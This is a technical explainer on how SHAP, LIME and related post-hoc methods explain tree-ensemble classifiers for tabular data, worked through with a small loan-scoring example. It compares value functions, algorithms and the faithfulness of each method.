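# SHAP, LIME, counterfactuals, rule extraction and prototypes for tabular classifiers: how they work, how faithful they are, and whom they serve

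## What are the five kinds of explanation, and what is being explained?

Post-hoc explanation methods describe how a trained machine-learning model arrives at its outputs. People use them when a model is too large to follow by reading it. In tabular data, each row is a case (such as a loan applicant) and each column is a feature (such as income, debt or time in a job). The models that need explaining there are usually tree ensembles, which add up the outputs of many decision trees or take a vote among them. The main methods for explaining a tree ensemble fall into five families: Shapley values, usually known as SHAP; local surrogates, the best known being LIME; counterfactuals; global surrogates, such as short rule lists; and prototypes or nearest neighbours.

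Lending is a typical setting. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed 118 firms for *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). Gradient-boosted trees made up 32% of reported uses of AI, followed by transformers, the type of neural network behind chatbots, at 10%. The explanation methods that firms reported most often were feature importance, a general ranking of the inputs, at 72%, and Shapley values, at 64%. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) describes boosted trees, often paired with a post-hoc explanation, as still the standard choice for an accurate credit scorecard.

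Trees are no longer the most accurate option, though. Baesens and colleagues compared 33 classification methods on 14 datasets of loan defaults, and tabular foundation models had the best average results. These are neural networks pretrained on huge numbers of mostly synthetic tables, which then predict on a new table without further training. In *TabFM*, Kong, Louidor Ilan and colleagues (2026) found much the same on the 51 datasets of the TabArena benchmark, where their untuned network beat tuned pipelines. Nobody can read these networks either. Most of the five families only need to query a model, so they also work on these networks. The fast exact algorithm for Shapley values and the random forest's measure of similarity do not, because both use the trees themselves.

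### Trees, forests and boosting

A decision tree is a flow chart of questions such as "is income above 40 thousand?". A case starts at the top, follows the branch for each answer, and ends in a leaf, which holds a fixed class or number.

To grow a tree, a learning algorithm puts all the training cases in one group and looks for the question that best separates the outcomes. Louppe (2014), in *Understanding Random Forests*, writes the gain from splitting a group t with a question s as

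Δi(s, t) = i(t) − p_L · i(t_L) − p_R · i(t_R)

where i measures how mixed a group is, and p_L and p_R are the shares of cases that go left and right. A common measure for two classes is the Gini index, 2p(1 − p), with p the share of (say) defaulters. Ten loans with five defaults score 0.5. A question that divides them into two groups of five, one with four defaults and the other with one, brings each group down to 0.32, for a gain of 0.18. The algorithm takes the question with the largest gain and repeats the search inside each new group until some stopping rule ends it. It never looks ahead, because finding the smallest tree that fits the data best is NP-complete, meaning that no one knows a fast general method.

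Trees grown this way are unstable, because changing a few training cases can change an early question and everything below it. The random forest, which Leo Breiman introduced in 2001, makes use of that instability. Each tree trains on its own sample of the data, drawn with replacement, which leaves out about 37% of the cases on average. At each split, the algorithm considers only a few randomly chosen features. The forest then combines the trees' predictions by majority vote or by averaging.

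Louppe's analysis shows why this works. If one tree's prediction has variance σ², and two trees' predictions have correlation ρ, the average of M trees has variance

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/M

Adding trees shrinks only the right-hand term. The left-hand term shrinks only if the trees differ more from one another, and choosing features at random makes them differ. Because the forest's accuracy comes from averaging over trees that disagree, a person who reads one tree may learn little about the forest.

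Gradient boosting builds its trees in sequence. Chen and Guestrin (2016), in *XGBoost*, the paper behind one of the most popular implementations, write the prediction for a case x as a plain sum of leaf scores:

ŷ = f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + f_K(x)

The algorithm adds each new tree to reduce the error left by the earlier ones. With squared error (halved, by convention), the best score for a leaf is the sum of its cases' remaining errors, divided by the number of cases plus a constant λ that pulls scores towards zero. Three cases with remaining errors of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.6 give 1.8/(3 + 1) = 0.45 when λ is 1. The algorithm usually scales this down further to leave room for later trees; multiplying by a rate of 0.1 gives 0.045. For a yes-or-no decision, the lender compares the total score with a threshold.

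A single boosted tree is therefore even less useful on its own than a tree from a forest. Each tree in a forest is a complete but unreliable predictor, whereas the 200th tree in a boosted model makes a small correction to the sum of the previous 199, so its leaf scores can't be interpreted without them.

### Why nobody can read the sum

A single small tree hardly needs a separate explanation. In *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles*, Liu, Mazumder and Radchenko (2025) fitted one to predict household income from the answers of 4,000 people in the 2022 General Social Survey. The tree has four leaves, so four sentences describe it completely, but it predicts poorly. Its R², the share of the variation in income that it accounts for in new data, was 0.28, compared with 0.55 for a boosted ensemble of 500 trees, each six questions deep. A tree of that depth has up to 2⁶ = 64 leaves,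 so writing out the ensemble could take up to 32,000 sentences.

The ensemble is hard to interpret partly because of its length and partly because many rules apply to each case. In a single tree, exactly one rule applies and determines the output. In the ensemble, 500 rules apply at once, one from each tree, with up to 3,000 conditions in total, and each rule contributes a small part of the output. The same feature can appear in dozens of these rules at different thresholds, raising the score in some and lowering it in others, so printing a case's path through every tree does not help, as Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) point out in *Explainable AI for Trees*. Breiman himself gave random forests an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability, in remarks quoted by Liu and colleagues.

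Ensembles are also hard to explain in theory. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) proves that, under standard assumptions such as P ≠ NP, explaining an ensemble is intractable even when every model in it has a small fixed size. The problem becomes tractable when there are only a few trees, but keeping the trees short is not enough if there are hundreds of them. These results apply to the worst case and to particular kinds of explanation, so some useful computations can still be efficient. For example, Lundberg and colleagues found an algorithm that computes exact Shapley values for the summed score of a tree ensemble in polynomial time, where the general method takes exponential time.

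### The vocabulary of explanation

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a trained model's behaviour, produced after training without changing the model. The alternative is to train a readable model, such as a short scorecard, from the start. Baesens and colleagues cite several recent algorithms that do this, often with little loss of accuracy, so lenders don't always have to choose an unreadable model and explain it afterwards.

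A local explanation covers one prediction, such as why the model refused a particular applicant, while a global explanation covers the model as a whole. The two can differ sharply because a feature that rarely matters may have a large effect when it does. In a model of mortality in the American population, Lundberg and colleagues found risk factors that had large effects on a small number of people, which an average over everybody would have hidden. Global methods for tree ensembles are older. According to *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026), local methods drew less attention until Lundberg and colleagues introduced the TreeSHAP algorithm.

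Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches what the model does, regardless of whether the model is right about the world. Suppose a model gives loan applicants lower scores for living at an odd-numbered address. An explanation that attributes a low score to the address is faithful, even though the model's rule is a bad one. An explanation that attributes the score to debt, because a sensible lender would consider debt, is unfaithful, and it is more dangerous because it sounds reasonable.

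An explanation can match a model's outputs without describing how the model works. If most people with high incomes also carry little debt, a rule about income will reproduce most decisions of a model that looks only at debt. Anyone who reads that rule as a description of the model will wrongly conclude that the model uses income. In *Interpreting Random Forests*, Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026) compared 12 ways of condensing a forest into something readable, over 11 simulated settings and 67 real datasets. The methods that agreed most with the forest's predictions were not reliably the ones that used the same variables as the forest. They conclude that agreement on predictions is not enough by itself to explain a forest.

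### What each method returns

SHAP shows how much each feature contributed to a prediction. It assigns each feature an amount, and the amounts add up exactly to the difference between that prediction and the average prediction. The rule for dividing the difference comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley devised it to share out a team's winnings.

LIME approximates the ensemble around one case with a simple, readable model. It generates artificial variants of the case, runs them through the ensemble, and fits the simple model to the results. This model is usually a weighted sum of a few features, and its weights are the explanation. They look much like SHAP values on a chart but are calculated differently.

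A counterfactual is a changed version of the case that receives a different decision. It shows what would have to change for the decision to be different. For example, the same application for a smaller loan might have been approved. The features that would be useful to change can differ from those that contributed most to the decision. An applicant's age may account for much of a low score, but a counterfactual that changes it is no use to the applicant.

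A global surrogate is a rule list or small tree that imitates the whole ensemble and so describes its general policy. Unlike the other explanations, it is itself a working model. Mairhöfer and colleagues note that SHAP values describe selected aspects of a forest but do not provide a model that can make predictions. A loan officer can run a new applicant through a rule list by hand and compare the result with the ensemble's.

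Prototypes and nearest neighbours explain a prediction with real cases instead of features or rules. A nearest neighbour is the past case most similar to the present one, and a prototype is a case chosen to represent a group. Similarity can be based on how the model treats the cases. Louppe describes one such measure for forests, the share of trees in which two cases land in the same leaf. Two applicants with quite different files may be close by this measure if the forest doesn't use the features on which they differ.

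### The loan example

We can check every one of these explanations by hand if the model has only three trees. Suppose a lender knows each applicant's annual income in thousands, debt as a percentage of income, and years in the current job. The trees work as follows.

- Tree 1 splits first on income. If income is 40 or less, it gives 0. If income is above 40, it splits on debt, and gives +2 if debt is at most 30% and 0 otherwise.
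- Tree 2 gives +1 if debt is at most 30%, and −1 otherwise.
- Tree 3 gives +1 if time in the job exceeds 2 years, and −1 otherwise.

The lender adds the three scores and approves the loan if the total is at least 1. Each feature has a single threshold, so there are only eight kinds of applicant, or cells. The last column of the table shows how 20 past applicants fall into them.

| Income | Debt | Time in job | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Tree 3 | Total | Decision | Past applicants |
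|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| above 40 | at most 30% | over 2 years | +2 | +1 | +1 | 4 | approve | 4 |
| above 40 | at most 30% | 2 years or less | +2 | +1 | −1 | 2 | approve | 4 |
| above 40 | over 30% | over 2 years | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 | refuse | 1 |
| above 40 | over 30% | 2 years or less | 0 | −1 | −1 | −2 | refuse | 1 |
| 40 or less | at most 30% | over 2 years | 0 | +1 | +1 | 2 | approve | 1 |
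| 40 or less | at most 30% | 2 years or less | 0 | +1 | −1 | 0 | refuse | 1 |
| 40 or less | over 30% | over 2 years | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 | refuse | 4 |
| 40 or less | over 30% | 2 years or less | 0 | −1 | −1 | −2 | refuse | 4 |

The model approves 9 of the 20 and refuses 11, and the average score across all 20 is 0.8. The score is constant within a cell, so incomes of 41 and 400 count the same, but going from 40 to 41 can add two points. Income and debt also interact, because a high income adds to the score only when debt is low.

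Among the past applicants, high income tends to go with low debt, and this pattern comes from the applicants rather than the model's trees. Eight of the ten with high incomes have low debt, compared with two of the ten with low incomes. Time in the job is unrelated to income or debt, because half of each group has more than 2 years. The example doesn't record who repaid, so we can use it to test whether an explanation is faithful to the model, but not whether the model makes good lending decisions.

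Three new applicants now apply.

| Applicant | Income | Debt | Time in job | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35 | 35% | 4 years | 0 | refuse |
| B | 45 | 35% | 4 years | 0 | refuse |
| C | 35 | 25% | 1 year | 0 | refuse |

A and B differ only in income. C has the same income as A, but less debt and a shorter time in the job. All three are one point below the threshold, but totals in this model change in steps of two, so the lowest approved total is 2.

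## How are Shapley values computed exactly for trees, and what do they mean?

Applicants A, B and C all score 0, which is 0.8 below the average of the 20 past applicants. SHAP divides that shortfall among income, debt and time in the job. Shapley's formula calculates each share from the scores used when some of the features are unknown. It doesn't specify those scores, and most of the disagreement about SHAP is about how to choose them.

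### The Shapley formula

Suppose we reveal an applicant's features one at a time. Before the first, our estimate of the score is the average, 0.8, and after the last it is the applicant's actual score. Each feature gets credit for the change in the estimate when we reveal it. Features interact, so the change can depend on the order, and the SHAP value is the average over all possible orders. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, write it as a sum over sets of features:

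φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

M is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i. The value function v gives the model's output when we know only the features in S. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i. With three features, the fraction is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 when S holds one feature, and 1/3 when S holds both of the others.

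Shapley proved that only this rule has all the following properties. The amounts add up to the difference between the prediction and the average (efficiency). Two features that make the same difference to every set get the same amount (symmetry). A feature that never makes a difference gets nothing (the dummy property). The values for a sum of two models are the sums of their values (additivity), so we can explain an ensemble one tree at a time and add up the results.

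The Shapley value is unique only if we require all of its defining properties. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, note that other rules become possible if we drop symmetry, the dummy property or additivity. Dropping efficiency allows the Banzhaf value, which weights all sets equally and whose amounts need not add up to the difference.

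Lundberg, Erion and Lee put more weight on a related property, consistency, which requires that if a model changes so that a feature has a larger effect, the value attributed to that feature must not fall. Saabas's older method for trees violates consistency because it considers features in only one order, the order in which the tree splits on them. In a small tree for disease risk, making cough matter more moved the split on cough to the root, and the Saabas method then gave cough less credit.

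### Filling in the unknown features

These properties don't determine v. A tree that splits on whether income is above 40 has no branch for an unknown income, so we have to supply a rule for that case. Software for trees uses two such rules.

The interventional value function takes the unknown features from background data, a set of reference rows. It keeps the applicant's known values, fills in the rest from each row in turn, runs every completed row through the model and averages the outputs:

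v(S) = (1/n) · Σ f(known values of the applicant, other values from row k)

The path-dependent value function needs no background data. When a tree splits on an unknown feature, the calculation follows both branches and weights each by the share of training cases that took it.

Suppose the 20 past applicants are both the training data and the background data, and we know only B's income, which is 45. Tree 1 gives 2 points when income is high and debt is low, and 0 otherwise. The interventional rule pairs B's income with the debt of each past applicant. Ten of the 20 have low debt, so tree 1 averages 1.0. The path-dependent rule follows B's income to the right-hand branch of tree 1, where the tree splits on debt. Eight of the ten past applicants in that branch have low debt, so the average is 1.6.

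Trees 2 and 3 each use one feature and average 0, so they contribute −1.0 to B's SHAP value for debt and +1.0 to its SHAP value for time in the job. The remaining tree, tree 1, averages 0.8 and outputs 0 for B.

- Interventionally, revealing income first moves tree 1 from 0.8 to 1.0, and debt then moves it to 0. Revealing debt first moves it straight to 0, and income then changes nothing. Income gets the average of +0.2 and 0, which is +0.1. Debt gets the average of −1.0 and −0.8, which is −0.9, and tree 2 brings it to −1.9.
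- With the path-dependent rule, revealing income first moves tree 1 from 0.8 to 1.6. Income gets the average of +0.8 and 0, which is +0.4. Debt gets the average of −1.6 and −0.8, and tree 2 brings it to −2.2.

For A, both rules give income −0.4, debt −1.4 and time in the job +1.0. A's low income leads directly to a leaf with value 0, so there is no unknown debt to fill in. The −0.4 compares A with the average applicant. It doesn't mean that a raise would help, since B is identical to A except for a raise and is still refused.

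A SHAP value also combines a feature's own effect with its share of any interaction, as Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues (2024) stress in *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees*. In tree 1, A's low income alone lowers the estimate by 0.8, and so does A's high debt alone. Together they also lower it by only 0.8, because the tree's estimate can't go below 0. The separate effects add up to −1.6, so the interaction is +0.8. Each feature gets half of it, which changes its value from −0.8 to −0.4. Lundberg, Erion and Lee define SHAP interaction values that report the two parts separately, with one number for each pair of features.

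### How TreeSHAP covers every subset at once

Applying the formula directly requires evaluating the trees for every set of known features. For T trees with up to L leaves each and M features, the running time grows as TL·2^M, and 100 features have about 10³⁰ subsets. TreeSHAP, which Lundberg, Erion and Lee introduced for the path-dependent rule, computes the same values in time proportional to TLD², where D is the depth of the deepest tree.

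The algorithm works leaf by leaf. Take the leaf of tree 1 that is worth 2 points. To reach it, a case must have high income and then low debt. Each of these features contributes one factor to the leaf's weight:

- If the feature is known, the factor is o, which is 1 when the applicant meets the condition and 0 otherwise.
- If the feature is unknown, the factor is z, the share of training cases that took the branch.

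For B, income has o = 1 and z = 0.5, and debt has o = 0 and z = 0.8. For any subset of known features, the leaf contributes the 2 points multiplied by one factor for each feature. With nothing known, it contributes 2 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8, and with income known, it contributes 2 × 1 × 0.8 = 1.6, as before.

TreeSHAP carries a short row of totals down the tree instead of listing every subset of features. It needs a separate total for each possible number of known features because the Shapley formula weights a subset by its size.

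1. At each branch, add the new feature with its o and z, and update the totals. Every existing subset gives rise to two: one in which the new feature is unknown, which keeps its size and gets multiplied by z, and one in which it is known, which grows by one and gets multiplied by o. The paper calls this step EXTEND, and it also applies the weights from the Shapley formula.
2. If the path has already asked about the same feature, first remove the old entry with the reverse operation, UNWIND. Then multiply the old and new factors and add the feature back once.
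3. At a leaf, take each feature on the path in turn. Remove it with UNWIND, add up the remaining totals to get a weight w, and credit the feature with (leaf value) × (o − z) × w.

For B's income, the only other feature on the path is debt. Debt is unknown in half the orders, with factor 0.8, and known in the other half, with factor 0, so w is their average, 0.4. Income's credit is 2 × (1 − 0.5) × 0.4 = 0.4. For debt, w is the average of 0.5 and 1, which is 0.75, so the credit is 2 × (0 − 0.8) × 0.75 = −1.2. Both values match those we found by listing the orders.

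A path has at most D different features, and removing one takes about D operations, so each leaf takes at most about D² operations. In the paper's test, explaining one prediction of a model with 100 features and 1,000 trees of depth 10 took 0.08 seconds.

### Faster algorithms

Later work removed most of the remaining computation. *Linear TreeShap* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2022) stores the totals for each leaf as a polynomial, in which the coefficient of yᵏ covers the subsets of one size. Because these polynomials can be added together, leaves that share part of a path can share the work. The running time for one tree falls from order LD² to order LD. On two datasets, with trees from 2 to 18 levels deep, the method was the fastest in every test. However, converting between forms of a polynomial can magnify rounding errors.

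Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026), in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, avoid the conversion by replacing the average over subset sizes with an integral. Imagine that every other feature is known with probability p. The Shapley value is the average effect of revealing feature i as p runs from 0 to 1. For B's income in tree 1 this is

2 × (1 − 0.5) × ∫₀¹ [ (1 − p) × 0.8 + p × 0 ] dp = 0.4

The function inside the integral is always a polynomial, so Gauss–Legendre quadrature, a standard method that integrates a function from its values at a few chosen points, is exact if it uses enough points. Eight points reached machine precision on all the models tested. Across 12 XGBoost models, the method ran 1.06 to 10.59 times as fast as TreeSHAP on an ordinary processor, with a median of 3.84. On graphics processors, it ran 1.84 to 6.95 times as fast as the previous best method. The gains were generally larger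 for pairwise interactions, up to 58 times on an ordinary processor, though the older method was still faster on graphics processors for three models. The new method also stayed accurate on trees more than 32 levels deep, where TreeSHAP's values stopped adding up properly. XGBoost's developers have merged it into the library.

*QuadraSHAP* (Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues, 2026) applies the same kind of integral to a wider class of models. The user chooses the largest acceptable error, and the method calculates in advance how many points to use. On a survival-analysis problem with 396,065 features, an exact explanation took about five minutes on a graphics processor, and allowing an error of one millionth cut that to 0.36 seconds.

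The interventional rule has a different bottleneck, because the original algorithm compares every case with every background row. Nadel and Wettenstein (2025), in *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic*, turn each comparison into a logical condition. Take B, the 2-point leaf, and one background row. At each question on the way to the leaf there are four possibilities:

- B goes towards the leaf and the background applicant does not, so B's value must be known.
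- The background applicant goes towards the leaf and B does not, so B's value must be unknown.
- Both go towards the leaf, so the question imposes no condition.
- Neither does, so no mixture of the two can reach the leaf.

Eight past applicants have high income and low debt. Compared with them, B reaches the leaf only if debt is unknown, so debt gets the full −2. Two have low income and low debt. Compared with them, B reaches the leaf only if income is known and debt is not, which gives income +1 and debt −1. The other ten have high debt, so B never reaches the leaf and both features get 0. Averaging over all 20 gives income 2/20 = +0.1 and debt −18/20 = −0.9, as before.

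Many background rows follow the same pattern of turns, so the algorithm counts the rows with each pattern and does the calculation once per pattern. The work grows with the number of cases plus the number of background rows, instead of their product. On a network-intrusion dataset with about 3 million cases and 5 million background rows, the algorithm took 162 seconds on a CPU and 16 on a GPU. The best earlier method took 44 minutes, and Nadel and Wettenstein estimate that the standard SHAP package would need eight years. The speedup shrinks for very deep trees, because the number of patterns can grow exponentially with depth.

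### Exact values for which question?

None of these algorithms changes the value function, so the path-dependent rule keeps a strange property, which the loan example shows. Tree 1 splits on income first, but it could split on debt first and still give every applicant the same score. The reordered tree would give 0 if debt is over 30%, and otherwise 2 if income is above 40 and 0 if not. The 20 past applicants are also symmetrical in income and debt, so a learning algorithm would have no basis for choosing one order over the other.

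B's explanation still changes. With debt at the root, the calculation averages over B's unknown debt at the top of the tree, where 10 of 20 training cases have low debt, instead of below the income question, where 8 of 10 do. So the estimate with only income known falls from 1.6 to 1.0. B's income value drops from +0.4 to +0.1, and the debt value goes from −2.2 to −1.9. The interventional values don't change, because they depend only on the model's outputs.

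*On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) presents two trees that compute the same function and are almost equally good by the usual splitting criteria. Yet for at least 27% of cases, path-dependent SHAP ranks a different feature first depending on which tree is used. Liu and colleagues prove that when features are correlated, path-dependent values can differ from interventional ones even with unlimited data.

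Wettenstein and colleagues acknowledge this inconsistency and say that the path-dependent rule is still the most widely used because it is fast. XGBoost and LightGBM use it for their built-in SHAP values, while the SHAP package defaults to the interventional rule. Two analysts can therefore compute "exact SHAP" values for the same model and correctly report different numbers.

TreeSHAP is exact in that it computes the sum over subsets without sampling error, but someone still has to choose the value function, which determines what the sum measures. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey attribution methods of this kind and conclude that all of them rest on assumptions, and that for Shapley values the value function is often the most consequential assumption. They also cite a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that no attribution method can meet a small set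 of reasonable requirements at once.

### Choosing the background data

With the interventional rule, the choice of background data determines whom the applicant is compared with. B's +0.1 for income comes entirely from two past applicants with low income and low debt. Suppose the lender compares B only with the nine applicants it approved. Their average score is 2.9, so the gap to explain is larger, and B's values become +0.1 for income, −3.9 for debt and +0.9 for time in the job. A's income value goes from −0.4 to −0.9. Both comparisons are legitimate, but the first explains why someone scored below the average applicant, and the second explains why they scored below the approved applicants. It is seldom clear from a chart of SHAP values which comparison was used.

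The size of the background data also affects accuracy. Filom and colleagues show that the mean squared error from using a sample is inversely proportional to the number of rows, so 100 times as many rows cut the typical error tenfold. Yet the SHAP package uses at most 100 rows for this calculation, and Nadel and Wettenstein report that it takes the first 100 of a longer table without warning. If the table is sorted by date or branch office, those rows may be quite unlike the rest. The faster algorithms are useful here mainly because they make it practical to use all the data. QuadraSHAP's error guarantee doesn't cover the error from using a sample, since it applies only to the integral.

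### Correlated features

High earners in the loan data usually have low debt. The interventional rule fills in B's unknown debt without regard to income, so half of the combinations it creates pair a high income with high debt, compared with two in ten among real high earners. Such combinations do exist, but the rule can also create impossible ones. If a model used income, loan size and the ratio of the two, filling them in separately would create applicants whose ratio contradicts their income and loan.

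Kumar and colleagues object that the model has learned nothing about such cases, so its outputs there are arbitrary yet still affect the explanation. They also describe an attack by Slack and colleagues that exploits this weakness. The attack uses a model that discriminates against real people but behaves fairly on the artificial rows, so its SHAP values make it look fair. Liu and colleagues answer that studying a model's behaviour on unusual inputs is legitimate if the aim is to understand the model itself.

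A third value function, the conditional rule, avoids impossible cases by averaging the score among people who share the applicant's known values. TreeSHAP's path-dependent rule was an attempt to approximate it, but the two differ in the loan example. Tree 2 averages +0.6 among past applicants with high incomes, because most of them have low debt. Learning B's income therefore raises the conditional estimate for tree 2, although tree 2 never uses income. The table gives the income value first and the debt value second. Time in the job is unrelated to income and debt, and gets +1.0 for A and B and −1.0 for C throughout.

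| Value function | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | −0.4, −1.4 | +0.1, −1.9 | −0.9, +1.1 |
| Path-dependent, income at root | −0.4, −1.4 | +0.4, −2.2 | −0.9, +1.1 |
| Path-dependent, debt at root | −0.4, −1.4 | +0.1, −1.9 | −1.2, +1.4 |
| Conditional | −0.7, −1.1 | +0.7, −2.5 | −1.5, +1.7 |

The conditional rule can credit a feature that the model doesn't use. Suppose the lender also has a payroll record that repeats each applicant's income, and the model ignores it. Under the interventional rule, the record gets 0. Under the conditional rule, B's income and the payroll record get +0.47 each, and debt falls from −2.5 to −2.73. The two copies together get more credit than income had alone, and debt's value changes too, although the model and the applicants are the same. Kumar and colleagues point out that two fairness audits of one model could disagree just because one of them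 included a redundant column.

Whether an explanation should credit a feature the model doesn't use depends on what we want to know. Kumar and colleagues give the example of redlining, where a lender uses neighbourhood as a stand-in for race. A conditional explanation can give race some of the credit even if the model never sees it, which may be what an investigator wants. Kumar and colleagues also report that Merrick and Taly consider such credit paradoxical and prefer the interventional rule. Janzing and colleagues prefer it too, on causal grounds, and Liu and colleagues tend to agree with their argument. The interventional rule seems better for explaining what a particular model does with its inputs, but it can't show that one feature is a proxy for another. Someone looking for proxies needs the conditional rule or a separate analysis of the data.

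Grouping income and debt partly solves this problem. In every row of the table, their values sum to −1.8 for A and B, and to +0.2 for C. The rules differ only in how they divide this sum between the two features. Filom and colleagues recommend grouping dependent features for this reason. The combined value is less detailed, but in this example it doesn't depend on the choice of value function.

### Scores, log-odds and probabilities

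The loan model adds points, so its SHAP values are in points. A boosted classifier usually adds log-odds. Its trees sum to ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of repayment, and TreeSHAP divides up that sum. A SHAP value of +1.0 therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed change in probability.

Suppose the loan score were the log-odds of repayment. Scores of 0, 2 and 4 would then mean probabilities of 50%, 88% and 98%, so the first two points would add 38 percentage points and the next two would add 10. In log-odds, having more than two years in the job adds 1.0 for every applicant who does. If we apply the interventional rule to the probability instead, it adds 16 percentage points for B but only 10 for an applicant who also has low debt. The starting point changes too, because the average probability is 60%, while the average score of 0.8 corresponds to a probability of 69%.

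Most readers find probabilities easier to understand, but log-odds are easier to compute because, unlike probabilities, they add up over the trees. Converting each SHAP value to a probability afterwards doesn't work, since the converted values no longer add up. An explanation therefore has to state whether its values are in log-odds or probabilities.

### Can SHAP credit an irrelevant feature?

A separate criticism is based on logic. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, call a feature relevant to a decision if it appears in at least one irreducible rule for that decision. Such a rule is a set of the applicant's feature values that guarantees the decision but would no longer do so if any value were removed. They show that an irrelevant feature can have a non-zero Shapley value, that a relevant one can have a value of exactly 0, and that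 both can happen in the same prediction. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in Boolean functions (those with only yes/no inputs and output) with any number of variables.

For example, applicant C's low income and short time in the job together guarantee a refusal whatever the debt, but neither does so alone. No irreducible rule for the refusal includes debt, so debt is irrelevant. Yet ranking the features by absolute SHAP value would put debt first, at +1.1, ahead of time in the job at −1.0 and income at −0.9.

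This problem arises partly because SHAP explained the score, while the rule explains the decision. If we count approval as 1 and refusal as 0, the average is 0.45, and C's interventional values are −0.34 for income, −0.27 for time in the job and +0.16 for debt. Debt now ranks last, though its value is still not 0. Explaining the decision instead of the score won't always correct the ranking, because the proofs about Boolean functions already apply to decisions.

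*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) traces the problem to the sum over all subsets. It argues that any group of players might form a team in a real game, but some sets of features should not count in an explanation. One could reply that importance and relevance are different things. C's low debt did raise the score, which would have been −2 with high debt, so a positive value correctly describes its effect on the score. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) rejects this reply. It notes that early advocates promised Shapley values would reflect any effect a feature has on the output, and argues that a value of 0 for a crucial feature breaks that promise.

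Supporters can also appeal to how people divide credit. Lundberg, Erion and Lee showed 34 people a tree in which fever and a cough together raise a risk from 20 to 80, and asked them to divide the 60 points between the two symptoms. The most common answer was an equal split, as Shapley values give. In Lundberg and colleagues' larger test, Shapley-based methods agreed with the human consensus in all 12 scenarios. But the tests used simple models and asked people to divide a change in a score, which is the task the formula performs, so they don't address what guarantees a decision.

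The critics' examples are therefore a good reason not to read a SHAP ranking as a list of the features that settled the outcome. For C, readers can see from the sign that debt pushed towards approval, so it can't be a reason for refusal. A zero is easier to misread, because a Shapley value is an average over orders. A feature that the decision depends on can still get a value of zero if it raises the output in some orders and lowers it in others.

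## Why does LIME give different answers for the same prediction?

LIME fits its explanation to the model's predictions on randomly generated cases, so two runs on the same applicant can produce different weights and even different lists of features. A larger sample reduces this noise. Changing LIME's settings, mainly the bins and the kernel width, can also change the results, and a larger sample doesn't remove those differences. An exact SHAP algorithm, by contrast, gives the same numbers every time it is run with the same value function and background data.

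### How LIME explains one row of a table

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME in 2016 for any classifier, including those for text and images. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) analyses the default version for tables, which handles continuous features such as income as follows.

1. Binning: LIME cuts the range of each feature into bins that hold equal shares of a reference dataset. The default is four.
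2. Sampling: It generates artificial cases, 5,000 by default. For each feature, it picks one of the bins at random and draws a value inside it from a bell curve cut off at the bin's edges.
3. Querying: It runs every artificial case through the model and records the output.
4. Weighting: It gives most weight to the cases that resemble the applicant. If k features have landed in a different bin from the applicant's, the weight is wᵏ, where w = exp(−1/(2ν²)) and ν is the kernel width. A small ν makes the weight fall quickly.
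5. Fitting: It recodes each artificial case as ones and zeros, with zⱼ = 1 if feature j is in the applicant's bin. It then finds the weighted sum that best matches the model's outputs, by minimising

Σᵢ wᵏ⁽ⁱ⁾ · [ f(xᵢ) − β₀ − Σⱼ βⱼzᵢⱼ ]²

plus a small penalty on large coefficients. The coefficients βⱼ are the explanation. LIME can also keep only a few features, so that the explanation stays short.

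The artificial cases come from the whole range of the data, so only the weights make the explanation local. The weights depend only on which bins a case shares with the applicant, so when the income boundary is 40, incomes of 41 and 400 count as equally far from A's 35. The LIME package's default width, ν = 0.75 × √d for d features, is wide enough that an artificial case sharing no bin with the applicant still has a weight of 0.41, however many features there are. Like the interventional rule for SHAP, LIME's sampling ignores correlations between features.

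### What LIME reports for applicant A

Applicant A has a low income, high debt and a long time in the job. Half of the 20 past applicants fall on each side of each of the model's thresholds, so we can use two bins per feature and put the boundaries at the thresholds. LIME then generates the eight kinds of applicant in roughly equal numbers. Their scores are

2 × (high income and low debt) + 2 × (low debt) − 2 × (short time in job)

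where each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Time in the job has a simple effect, and LIME finds it exactly: a short time costs 2 points at any kernel width. But income matters only in combination with low debt. LIME's weighted sum has no term for combinations, so the fit has to spread this one over the separate features.

A high income adds 2 points to the artificial cases with low debt and nothing to those with high debt. The fitted effect of high income is the weighted average of these two effects. A has high debt, so low debt counts as a changed bin, and the low-debt cases hold w/(1 + w) of the total weight. The fitted effect is therefore 2w/(1 + w).

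| Weight kept per changed bin (w) | Effect of high income | Effect of low debt | Surrogate's score for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no weighting) | 1.00 | 3.00 | −0.50 |
| 0.74 (default width) | 0.85 | 2.85 | −0.36 |
| 0.1 (narrow kernel) | 0.18 | 2.18 | −0.02 |
| Actual result for A, changing one feature alone | 0 | 2 | 0 |

(Garreau and von Luxburg give the default width as √(0.75d) instead, which would make w 0.80 and the income effect 0.89.)

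Raising A's income alone changes the score by 0, but LIME's fitted effect is close to 0 only when the kernel is very narrow. The 0.85 correctly describes how much income matters on average among applicants with varied debts, with somewhat more weight on those who resemble A. But LIME would show it to A as −0.85 for "income ≤ 40", and A could easily conclude that a raise would help.

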